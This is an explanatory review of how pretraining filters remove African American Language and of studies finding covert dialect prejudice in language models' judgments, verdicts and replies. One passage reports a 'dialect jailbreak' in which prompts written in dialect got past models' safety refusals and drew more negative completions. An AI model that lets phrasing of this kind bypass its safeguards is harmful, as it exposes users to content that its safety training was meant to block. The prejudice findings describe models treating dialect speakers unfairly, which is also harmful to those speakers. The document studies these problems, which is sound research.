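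Xu and colleagues blame the labels, because crowd workers often mark AAL as toxic and all four methods depend on their judgments. If they are right, a classifier trained on better labels would do less harm to AAL at the same strictness, but neither team tested one.

### Quality filters and general ability

Developers use quality filters because they raise benchmark scores. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this gain in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, changing one thing about the corpus at a time, and then fine-tuned each one on the tasks used to test it. They scored toxicity with Perspective and quality with the classifier used for Google's PaLM, which had Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its reference corpus. The table gives average question-answering results for models trained on C4 without its blocklist.

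| Pages removed | Share of text kept | Change against no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality | 84% | +1.0% |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2% |
| Lowest quality | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |
| Most toxic | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic | 95% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic | 86% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |

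The mildest quality filter did best, which fits Gao's earlier finding that accuracy rises and then falls as a filter tightens. Most of the classifier's benefit therefore comes from removing the worst tenth of the text. Stricter settings, the ones likely to remove a readable thread about basketball, helped less on average. They also hurt answers to questions about books, by 6.7% at the strictest setting, even though the reference corpus included books.

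Toxicity filters made models worse at almost every setting, though some of the loss may come from having less text. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text were also the worst at recognizing toxic language. Quality filters made models more likely to produce toxic language. This may be partly because books, which scored high on quality, also contained more profanity than other sources. But removing the pages with the highest quality scores increased toxic output too, so Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't explain the results.

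The choice of sources affected performance more than any of these filters did. Training on the Pile without its Common Crawl portion, about a quarter of the text, lowered average performance by 4.8%. Leaving out the Pile's social media and conversation, about 1% of the text, raised it by 0.4%. None of the test questions measured how well a model handles conversation, so a developer who went by this average would see no reason to keep that text.

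Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether training on cleaner text makes a model better at all text, including text unlike its training data. They first created collections of varying quality by shuffling the words in different shares of the documents. Models trained on mostly intact collections generally predicted the more scrambled ones better than models trained on those scrambled collections did. When the researchers repeated the test with collections sorted by a quality classifier, models trained on high-scoring pages did not consistently predict low-scoring pages better than models trained on the low-scoring pages did.

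That result gives no reason to expect a model trained on classifier-filtered text to handle vernacular writing such as AAL better than an unfiltered model, which has seen more of it. Such an improvement would be an easy defense of strict filters, and it might occur if "quality" worked like word order. However, the experiment did not test dialects separately.

The same team also found that copying the reference corpus isn't the best use of the classifier. They used the top 20% of a web crawl as a new reference corpus, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it answered 50.1% of the test questions correctly. They also trained a second classifier with this text as its reference, and a model trained on the top 1% it chose scored 53.8%. They recommend using such classifiers mainly to remove bad pages at scale, and advise against selecting a tiny "golden" subset.

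### Large models and scarce text

The case for filtering may weaken as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. An English detector kept 28% of the sample, and the whole DCLM pipeline kept 2%. They trained models of various sizes on each version, repeating the text many times to see how good a model it could produce with unlimited compute.

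At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the raw sample did worse than most of those trained on filtered text. At 330 million parameters and above, the models trained on raw text eventually did better than those trained with any of the five filters. The test text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written textbooks, so the raw-text models were better even at predicting tidy, mostly standard English. The larger models also ended up better when the researchers added pages of shuffled words, perhaps because a shuffled page still shows which words belong together.

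A simple mathematical model offers one explanation. Imagine several prediction tasks whose inputs never overlap, and a linear model with room for $r$ of them. Its smallest possible error is

$$\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2+\text{noise}$$

where the $\sigma_j$ measure the strength of the separate patterns in the data, from largest to smallest. A model with enough room learns them all, and junk costs it nothing. A model without enough room drops the weakest. Since a pattern counts for less when it is rare, AAL grammar could be among the first to go in a small model, even without a filter. The analogy is loose, because AAL and standard English share most of their words and so do overlap.

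No one yet has enough compute to justify skipping filtering on these grounds. With a model of one billion parameters, training on raw text overtook training on text filtered by a standard set of rules after about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens and predict that raw text would overtake filtered text at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. This prediction is an extrapolation far beyond the sizes they tested.

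In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion for German. They trained each 350-million-parameter model on a total of 100 billion tokens, using either varied text or repeated passes through a smaller selection.

| Training text | Unique tokens | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Random German pages | 100 billion | 34.35 |
| Coherent pages | 100 billion | 36.48 |
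| Informative pages | 65 billion | 38.04 |
| Educational pages | 33 billion | 38.62 |
| Pages that pass all three filters | 28 billion | 39.24 |
| Random pages, then pages that pass all three | 78 billion | 37.64 |

The strictest selection won by 4.89 points even though the model read it 3.6 times. In further experiments the advantage lasted beyond seven passes.

The two studies can both be right because one was limited by computing power and the other by text. The German models could be trained on only about a quarter of the available pages, so every poor page took the place of a better one. Mohri and colleagues continued training until it stopped helping, and in that case a strict filter leaves too little text to learn from; the DCLM pipeline cut their sample to about 14 million tokens. Filtering makes sense when computing power is scarce relative to text, but less so as text becomes the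 scarcer of the two. German has much less text than English, but the German pool was roughly 40 times larger than the largest sample in the other study, and the German models were small.

The results may also disagree partly because they rest on different measures. The German team scored models on benchmarks, many of them school-style questions, while *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports its main results as losses. Nait Saada and colleagues had already shown that a filter can improve one of these measures and worsen the other.

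In the German study, Aynetdinov and colleagues included a corpus that another team had assembled partly by scoring grammar and style. It did worse than random text, at 33.14, which they attribute to the weaker models used to score its documents. The documents were also unusually short, so the result can't show that grammar is useless as a criterion, only that developers shouldn't assume grammatical pages make better training data.

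### What keeping vernacular text would cost

A developer could restore AAL without loosening the filter for other text. FineWeb contains about 4.5 billion tokens labeled AAL, by the generous estimate in the earlier audit figures. Adding all of them to FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, would make it about 0.35% larger. In the tests by Longpre and colleagues, quality and toxicity filters changed average scores by about 3% at most, even when they removed around half of C4. Adding so little text would probably have no detectable effect on benchmark scores.

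It is hard to find text worth adding. According to Mohri and colleagues, a large model can tolerate junk but is harmed by text that is convincingly wrong. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital. They checked web pages on a few academic subjects and found that pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. AAL on the web has no such margin. When AAL speakers read passages from C4, they doubted that a native speaker was the writer of about half of those with AAL features. A parody that scatters "be" at random teaches the wrong grammar, just as the Copenhagen pages teach the wrong capital, so restoring every labeled page might teach a model more AAL words but worse AAL grammar.

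Loosening the filter for everyone gives up more of its benefit, but perhaps less than developers fear. In the German experiment, a filter that kept all coherent pages let through 61% of documents and still captured about 44% of the strictest filter's gain. Using half the training budget on random pages and the rest on the strictest selection captured about two thirds. A schedule like this would let a model train on vernacular text early without giving up most of the benefit of later selection. The team did not check what its models retained from the early pages.

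Removing the last few percent of a kind of text from a corpus may harm a model more than removing the first few. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) compares six one-billion-parameter models trained on different corpora under otherwise identical conditions. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on one set of scientific papers. Those papers were full of formatting code that uses curly brackets, and C4's rules delete any page containing one. Models whose corpora included papers and other curated sources did not fail this way. The comparison with AAL is imperfect, because filters rarely remove AAL so completely and it shares far more with standard English than formatting code does.

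Adding dialect text after pretraining has a visible drawback. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from places such as India, Jamaica and Nigeria. They then trained the models on instructions and on preferences between replies. The table shows scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks and on a language-understanding test reworded in AAL.

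| Model and test | Original | After dialect text | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 70.0 | 55.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 46.5 | 45.4 | 48.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, reasoning | 48.7 | 41.0 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AAL | 56.1 | 50.3 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AAL | 43.2 | 38.8 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B, AAL | 52.8 | 42.3 | 45.1 |

Training on dialect text lowered the reasoning scores of all three models, by 1.1 to 14.1 points. Later training more than made up for the loss in two of them. The final column shows the results of one preference training method. Two other methods left Llama's reasoning score at 30.7 and 34.1, far below where it began.

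These figures are a poor guide to how much harm dialect text would do during pretraining. Scores on the AAL test fell too, which looks more like general damage from a burst of unfamiliar training than like a model losing standard English as it gains dialect. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on 20 million tokens of standard English instead. Painter and colleagues cite work on Québec French in which similar training narrowed the dialect gap with little harm to benchmark scores. Mixing the same text in from the start would avoid the abrupt change at the end.

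### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained models that differ only in their quality filter and then measured prejudice against dialect speakers. The FineWeb comparison comes closest, but it measured how well models predict AAL tweets. *Dolma* plots the same measure for different versions of its web pipeline. A model may predict AAL badly without being prejudiced against its speakers, or predict it well because its training data contained a lot of text mocking the dialect.

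*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) shows that this design is feasible. It compares models trained with and without discussion of AI in their corpora, and measures how often they make misaligned choices. Once the corpus contained extra examples of AI behaving well, filtering out other discussion of AI added only marginal gains. If dialect worked the same way, adding ordinary AAL conversation might help more than relaxing a filter, but this analogy has yet to be tested.

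A study that could settle the matter would train the same model on five corpora:

1. Web text without a quality filter.
2. The same text after a strict quality filter.
3. A random selection from the first corpus, as large as the second.
4. The filtered text plus AAL pages that native speakers have checked.
5. The filtered text plus an equal amount of casual standard English from similar sites.

Every model would need to train on the same number of tokens. Comparing the filtered text with the random selection would separate the effect of what the filter removes from the effect of losing text in general. Comparing the two supplemented corpora would separate the effect of dialect from that of register, which the audits mostly could not do. If adding AAL reduced prejudice and adding casual standard English did not, the filter's removal of AAL would be part of the cause of that prejudice.

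Researchers could measure prejudice by adapting the matched-guise method used in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). That paper found that larger models show more covert prejudice against AAL speakers, so finding little prejudice in a small model would not rule it out in larger ones. The study would need to include models of several sizes and test each base model before and after identical post-training.

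It would also need repeated runs, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and each corpus gets $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference between two corpora is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With three runs per filter and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a real difference of 1 or 2 points could easily go unnoticed. That standard deviation is realistic for benchmark accuracy. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found standard deviations of up to 2 points between repeated runs of their largest models.

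Their project has already done much of the training this experiment needs. It publicly released 1,050 models in 14 sizes, trained on 25 corpora with three runs each. Some of the corpora differ only in how strict a quality filter is. One group starts from DCLM's selection and keeps the top 10% or 3% as scored by the FineWeb-Edu classifier. So far the team has tested the models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Anyone with modest computing power could run a matched-guise test on them, though the largest has only one billion parameters and none of the corpora has AAL added back.

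## What models assume about people who write in dialect

Researchers have run matched-guise tests on dozens of language models since 2024. Most of the models associated African American Language (AAL) with worse traits than they did standard English. Without an experiment that isolates the effect of quality filters, the case against them has to rest on indirect evidence, such as which dialects evoke which stereotypes.

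### The same message in two varieties

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted Wallace Lambert's method to text in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They took 2,019 tweets in AAL, each with a standard English translation, and put them one at a time into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then recorded the probability the model assigned to trait words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race.

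For a trait $x$, a prompt $v$ and $n$ pairs of AAL texts $a_i$ and standard texts $s_i$, the association score is

$$q(x;v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(x\mid v(a_i))}{P(x\mid v(s_i))}$$

Suppose there are two pairs. In one, "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the AAL tweet and 0.2% after the translation, which gives $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. In the other, the probability is 0.2% after both, which gives 0. The average is 0.20, and since $e^{0.20}\approx 1.22$, "lazy" is typically about 22% more likely after AAL. A negative score would mean that the trait is typically more likely after the standard English translation.

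The translations change tone as well as grammar. For example, one tweet ends "cus they be feelin too real", and its translation ends "because they feel too real", which is less casual. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also tested single features of AAL with short phrases such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". They also ran the main test on unrelated AAL and standard English tweets, since people who write differently often write about different things.

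### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The trait words came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies in which Americans picked the adjectives that best described ethnic groups. The first study dates from 1933 and a later follow-up from 2012. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All five are now old, so the results describe the models of that time.

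The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with AAL were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead of using dialect, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with a named race overt stereotypes and those with dialect covert stereotypes.

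They also found that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any experiments had recorded among people, including those from 1933. The comparison is imperfect because the Princeton participants described a named group, while the models described the writers of particular tweets. Asking people to judge the same tweets would give a closer comparison.

Individual dialect features also evoked the stereotype. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the preprint of the same study, measures the strength of a stereotype as the average score of the adjectives from 1933 minus that of the other adjectives. The strength was 0.111 for habitual *be*, 0.070 for "finna", 0.058 for a missing copula and 0.013 for a missing third-person -s. All four are above zero, so casual spelling cannot be the whole explanation.

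Hofmann and colleagues scored 84 occupations in the same way. The models associated AAL least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. They also associated it strongly with singers, musicians and comedians, in line with an old stereotype about Black entertainers. Jobs more strongly associated with AAL tended to be less prestigious, and across all the models this association accounted for about 19% of the variation in prestige. The relationship was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5 alone or for the smallest version of T5, where it ran in the opposite direction.

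In two mock trials, the only evidence was a tweet that had nothing to do with a crime. The models chose "convicted" over "acquitted" for 68.7% of texts in African American Language (AAL) and 62.1% of texts in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over life in prison for 27.7% of AAL texts and 22.8% of standard ones. Some model versions showed no gap or a reversed one, and the preprint gives the results for each.

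| Model | Convicted, AAL | Convicted, standard | Death, AAL | Death, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest | 55.8% | 56.0% | 45.7% | 35.6% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 82.1% | 77.7% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 63.3% | 44.2% | 42.1% | 31.3% |
| T5, second smallest | not tested | not tested | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

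The tweets' topics probably contributed to the gap in death sentences, which was 8.5 percentage points for unrelated tweets but only 3 points for pairs with the same meaning. A real trial would also have evidence about the crime, which might or might not outweigh the effect of dialect.

### Model size and human feedback

Larger models predicted African American Language (AAL) better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. The increase in covert prejudice is worrying if it holds generally, because developers have kept building larger models. But the evidence for a trend is limited, because the largest size group contained only GPT-3.5, which was also trained differently from the smaller models.

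To study the effect of training on human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, a predecessor trained without it. They rated the top five adjectives for each model on a scale from −2 (very unfavorable) to 2 (very favorable). The score for overt stereotypes improved from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The score for covert stereotypes moved from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance.

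Human feedback therefore widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes by making the overt ones more favorable. The comparison involves only one pair of models and does not show that feedback made covert prejudice worse. But it suggests that a developer who tests only for slurs and insults about named groups could wrongly conclude that a model is fair.

### Newer models and named dialects

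*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts in AAL and standard English. Every model was less likely to call the AAL texts professional and their writers hireable, with average gaps of 77 and 31 percentage points. Sixteen of the 19 also rated the AAL writers as less intelligent, with an average gap of 18 points.

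The gap in inferred intelligence is more telling than the gap in professional tone, though the latter is the largest. Many employers use "professional" to mean standard English, so a model could mark AAL down for tone by applying the usual definition. Judging intelligence differently when the same sentence is written in another dialect is harder to defend. Törnberg used only 15 introductions and 20 messages, and built the AAL versions by applying a list of features, which may have given them more dialect features than ordinary writing has.

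When Törnberg changed the name in a biography instead of the dialect, the hiring result reversed. All 19 models called people with typically Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected for the best-known test of hiring bias, in which identical applications carry different names. Most of the models still rated people with Black names as more aggressive and less self-disciplined.

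The size of the bias can also depend on whether a model sees the texts separately or together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the gap between paired tweets on each trait as the average difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of that difference. When the models saw one tweet at a time, the gap was about 0.6 to 0.7 for being articulate and close to zero for being determined. When they saw both tweets together, most gaps grew, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. An employer who asks a model to rank two applicants may therefore get a more biased judgment than one who asks about each separately.

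Kondapally and colleagues also trained one Llama model to rate an AAL tweet the same way it had rated the tweet's standard English translation. This training narrowed the gap in ratings on about half of the traits but widened it on others, so it is not yet a reliable fix.

In their side-by-side test, telling the models which tweet was in AAL often made the gap larger. German dialects show a similar effect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, 2025) paired sentences from seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic, with standard German. All the models tested associated the dialect speakers with negative adjectives and made decisions that reflected those associations. Calling someone a dialect speaker increased the bias more than using the dialect did.

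Both papers present this as contrary to earlier findings that explicit labels reduce bias. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while the newer studies named a way of speaking. Developers have strong reasons to stop models from insulting Black people and have probably thought much less about labels such as "speaks Bavarian". The results are compatible if post-training has reduced bias when a race is named but not when a dialect is named.

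*Dialect vs Demographics* compared how two open models responded when users stated their identity and when they wrote in dialect. Haq and Saldías asked the models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user claimed to be Black, white or Singaporean, and in others the instruction was in AAL or Singapore English. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black, but hardly ever when the instruction was in dialect. Completions of the dialect prompts were slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text. They were also more negative, especially on politics and religion.

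Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", since dialect seemed to get past the models' safety training, but casual wording might have had the same effect. Each dialect had one fixed instruction. The AAL one began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the standard one was a plain request, and the experiment did not include a casual instruction in standard English. Either way, the result reverses the usual disadvantage only if the user wanted an answer and did not mind its tone.

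### Tenants, neighbors and roommates

AAL differs from standard English in both its prestige and the race people associate with it. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tried to separate these two factors by adding two Nigerian varieties. Nigerians use Nigerian Standard English in schools and formal settings, while many speak Nigerian Pidgin, which people often dismiss as broken English.

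Abdullah and Orji gave ten open models 260 sentences in all four varieties and asked about the writer as a tenant, a neighbor or a roommate. Abdullah told Smith that housing let them test whether bias changes as a relationship becomes more personal (Smith 2026, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*). They scored positive and negative adjectives much as Hofmann and colleagues had.

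The following table subtracts their average score for positive adjectives from their average score for negative ones. A figure above zero means the models treated the variety worse than American standard English.

| Variety | Tenant | Neighbor | Roommate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

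These figures conflict with two of the paper's conclusions. Abdullah and Orji describe Pidgin as the most heavily penalized variety, but its scores for positive adjectives also rose, by between half and three quarters as much as its scores for negative ones. For a roommate, both "loud" and "quiet" became more likely. The rise in positive scores left Pidgin with a smaller net penalty than AAL in all three roles. Abdullah and Orji also say the models favor Nigerian Standard English for tenants but penalize it for neighbors and roommates. They averaged all the adjectives together, which counts a drop in negative words against the writer. When positive and negative adjectives are separated, the models favored Nigerian Standard English in all three roles.

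The favorable result still supports the idea that prestige matters, because both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality. But it may reflect the formality of the text more than its link to Nigeria. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them, but the Nigerian Standard English was more formal than the tweets in American standard English.

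The effects were also modest. Dialect shifted the scores only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as changing a writer's favorite color from red to blue. Abdullah and Orji therefore focused more on which words changed. AAL made "shady" 74% more likely for a neighbor. Pidgin made "corrupt" 68% more likely for a tenant and more than doubled the probability of "foreign" for a neighbor. "Foreign" could be a reasonable guess about someone writing Pidgin to an American landlord, but nothing in the sentences justified "corrupt", which matches a familiar stereotype about Nigerians and fraud.

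### Impressions inside the model

Models do not reliably report their impressions of users. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, had three open models write messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", then showed each model its own messages and asked for its impression of the user. When asked "What is your impression of me?", the models mostly gave flattering answers. They identified whether the user was meant to be warm or cold 48% to 52% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

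Deas and McKeown next trained linear probes to predict the intended trait from the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of those numbers. The best probes were right about 80% to 90% of the time for warmth and 75% to 85% for competence, so the models had encoded an impression that did not appear in their outputs. Use of AAL in a message was one of the features that helped predict that impression.

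The messages show that models connect spelling with ability. When asked to write a message from a caring but unintelligent user, Llama 3.1 wrote "hey i dont no alot bout computors". This spelling is not AAL, and people also associate misspelling with low intelligence, but a model that uses nonstandard spelling to portray low intelligence may also infer low intelligence from it.

### Prejudiced text or missing text

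These associations could come from prejudice in the text that filters kept, since the web contains parodies of AAL, complaints about bad grammar and stories in which vernacular speakers are fools or criminals. They could also come from the absence of ordinary AAL. Without it, a model might treat the dialect as defective English or associate its writers with the few unusual contexts where it appears. Both causes can contribute, since a parody has more influence when there is little genuine conversation to outweigh it.

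Hofmann and colleagues tested whether any text that is hard to predict evokes the same stereotypes by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing letters and words in the standard English tweets. The garbled text was much harder for GPT-2 to predict than AAL, with perplexities of 882 and 339. Yet across GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, it evoked the 1933 stereotypes only about half as strongly (0.048 against 0.097), so unfamiliarity cannot explain everything. Half is still a lot for random typos, and it suggests that departures from standard English lead models to associate the writer with negative traits even when those departures belong to no dialect.

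The trend with model size, if it is real, is also evidence against the idea that the prejudice comes from unfamiliarity with AAL. Larger models predicted AAL better but were more prejudiced.

If models learn prejudice from their training text, different dialects should evoke different stereotypes, and they did: AAL evoked "shady" and Pidgin evoked "corrupt". A lack of examples could make a model uncertain, but it could not explain the association with "corrupt". In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, AAL versions of stories also evoked the 1933 stereotypes more strongly (0.029) than versions of the same stories in Appalachian English (0.015) or Indian English (0.006). The 1933 adjectives describe an American stereotype of Black people, so a low score for Indian English does not mean that models associate its speakers with good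 traits. With RoBERTa, Indian English scored almost as high as AAL.

Other results are more consistent with missing training text. Pidgin made adjectives with opposite meanings more likely at the same time, as one might expect if the model had learned little about the people who write it. Abdullah and Orji also report a correlation of 0.92 between a variety's perplexity and its association with negative adjectives. But the correlation rests on only four data points, one for each variety, and with so few points, two unrelated measures would correlate at least that strongly about 8% of the time.

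The stereotypes were weaker in T5 (0.073) than in GPT-2 (0.099). In the audit by Deas and colleagues, documents labeled AAL were about seven times as common in T5's corpus, C4, as in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's corpus. This rough comparison is only a further hint that more AAL in the training data weakens the stereotypes, because the two models also differ in design and training task.

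Neither explanation necessarily implicates filters. Filters don't create parody, but they can change how much of the remaining AAL is parody. Suppose a crawl has 20 pages of AAL parody and 80 pages of ordinary AAL. A filter that removes half of the parody and 90% of the ordinary writing leaves 10 parody pages and 8 ordinary ones, so parody rises from 20% of the total to 56%. If the filter instead removes 90% of the parody and half of the ordinary writing, 2 parody pages and 40 ordinary ones remain, and parody falls to 5%.

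C4's blocklist removed AAL at a high rate, but it may have made the resulting model less prejudiced. AAL speakers judged a smaller share of the remaining texts to be stereotypical, though they barely agreed on which ones. Comparable figures for educational filters, which remove far more AAL, are hard to find.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that filters and human feedback remove overt racism, because developers know about it, but let covert prejudice through. This is plausible for toxicity filters, but the gap between overt and covert stereotypes can arise without one. GPT-3's web text went through a quality classifier instead, and before any human feedback the model's overt stereotypes were already mildly favorable and its covert ones strongly unfavorable.

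Quality filters might also add to the prejudice through the standard English text they keep. An educational filter is likely to keep a grammar lesson that lists "ain't" and double negatives as mistakes, and a model trained on such lessons learns to connect those forms with ignorance. If such lessons add to the prejudice, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu should associate AAL with ignorance more strongly than one trained on FineWeb.

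## How models answer dialect users, and what those users want

People who write to a chatbot in African American Language (AAL) usually just want an answer. In tests, models from 2024 and earlier tended to reply to AAL in standard English, and their answers were wrong more often than when the same questions were written in standard English. Black Americans in a 2025 survey often preferred standard English replies in formal settings, but many wanted to be able to switch.

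Understanding a variety and writing in it are separate skills. A doctor from Ohio can understand a patient from Glasgow without putting on a Scottish accent, and the patient would probably prefer that she didn't. A model could understand AAL perfectly but always reply in standard English, or write passable AAL but misread a question asked in it.

### Messages in ten Englishes

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith et al., 2024) tested how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now old, replied to everyday messages in ten varieties of English. The researchers chose ten distinctive features of each variety, such as the missing copula in AAL, and counted them in about 50 messages per variety and in GPT-3.5's replies.

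| Variety | Source of messages | Features in messages | Features in replies | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | Reddit | 295 | 230 | 78% |
| Standard British | Reddit | 291 | 210 | 72% |
| Indian | Letters | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Nigerian | Letters | 44 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Kenyan | Letters | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Irish | Letters | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| AAL | Tweets | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Scottish | Letters | 37 | 1 | 3% |
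| Singaporean | Text messages | 40 | 1 | 3% |
| Jamaican | Letters | 51 | 1 | 2% |

The features for standard American English include the verb "is" and the -s on "he swims", which appear in almost any paragraph of standard English. A model that ignored the sender's style would therefore score well in the first row. The table is good evidence that GPT-3.5 wrote standard English to everybody, but poor evidence that it adapted to Americans.

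The few features the replies kept from the other eight varieties were mostly words the model repeated from the message, such as "nyama choma", a Kenyan dish. The AAL messages left out the copula about 15 times, and the replies never did. About 45% of the British writers' messages had recognizably British spelling, but only about 5% of the replies did.

GPT-3.5 kept more features of English varieties from populous countries, which Fleisig and colleagues take as a sign that the amount of training data matters. The relationship with population is loose, though. African Americans outnumber Scots about eight to one, yet the model kept 3% of the features of both African American English and Scottish English.

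Native speakers then rated 879 replies on five-point scales. They rated GPT-3.5's ordinary replies to the eight nonstandard varieties 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than its replies to standard American and British English. They also rated its comprehension of the messages 9% lower. These percentages compare average ratings, not the share of replies that were demeaning or stereotyping. The raters also found the replies to nonstandard varieties about 10% more respectful, perhaps because standard English struck them as polite.

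AAL was a partial exception. Its speakers rated the replies they got as more condescending than speakers of the standard varieties rated theirs, but no more stereotyping. Their ratings for demeaning content were also among the lowest of the eight. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have worked on AAL specifically, though they had no evidence that it did.

Each group rated only the replies to its own variety. Jamaican and American raters may use a five-point scale differently, and they read replies to different messages, so the gaps between varieties are less certain than they look from the percentages.

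### The same problem asked in AAL

Unlike ratings, which depend partly on taste, answers to math problems can be marked right or wrong. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 AAL speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and scheduling. Other AAL speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and people who don't speak AAL checked that no essential information was missing. In late 2024, the researchers tested 13 models on the original and rewritten problems, a benchmark they named ReDial. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of these models solved.

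| Model | Standard English | AAL | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 |
| Phi-3 Small | 53.0 | 42.1 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 13 | 59.7 | 52.9 | 6.8 |

Only Llama 3 8B's drop was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-o1, the strongest model tested, had one of the smallest drops, so the gap may be smaller in the models that have replaced these.

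About four fifths of GPT-4o's drop came from the 240 scheduling problems, which ask for the shortest time a task could take when some steps can overlap. Its score on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the prompt told GPT-4o to reason step by step, the gap on these problems shrank from 47 points to 10. It may have been answering many of the AAL versions without working them out.

Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering. This generally raised scores, but models still did worse on the AAL versions than on the original standard English questions without rephrasing. The replies also tended to be longer, so an AAL speaker who used this method could pay more than a standard English speaker and still get a worse answer.

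Unfamiliar spelling explains only part of the problem. The researchers added typos to the standard English questions until they were as hard to predict as the AAL ones, and the larger models still did better on those than on the AAL questions. Some errors came from phrasing. For example, GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark rather than an instruction to give the function that name.

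The AAL versions are also much chattier, because the guidelines let the rewriters add fillers. One programming problem now opens with "Aight, Listen." A third set of questions in casual standard English would show how much of the drop comes from register rather than dialect. Some of the AAL is debatable too. "How much money John be missin'" uses habitual *be* for a single school trip, though the form normally marks something that recurs.

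Microsoft trained Phi-3 on carefully curated, textbook-like data, so if strict data selection made models worse at understanding AAL, the Phi-3 models should have lost the most points. The three of them lost 7.1 points on average, compared with 6.8 for all 13 models. This doesn't support the filtering explanation, but the evidence is weak because the Phi-3 models also differ from the others in size and design.

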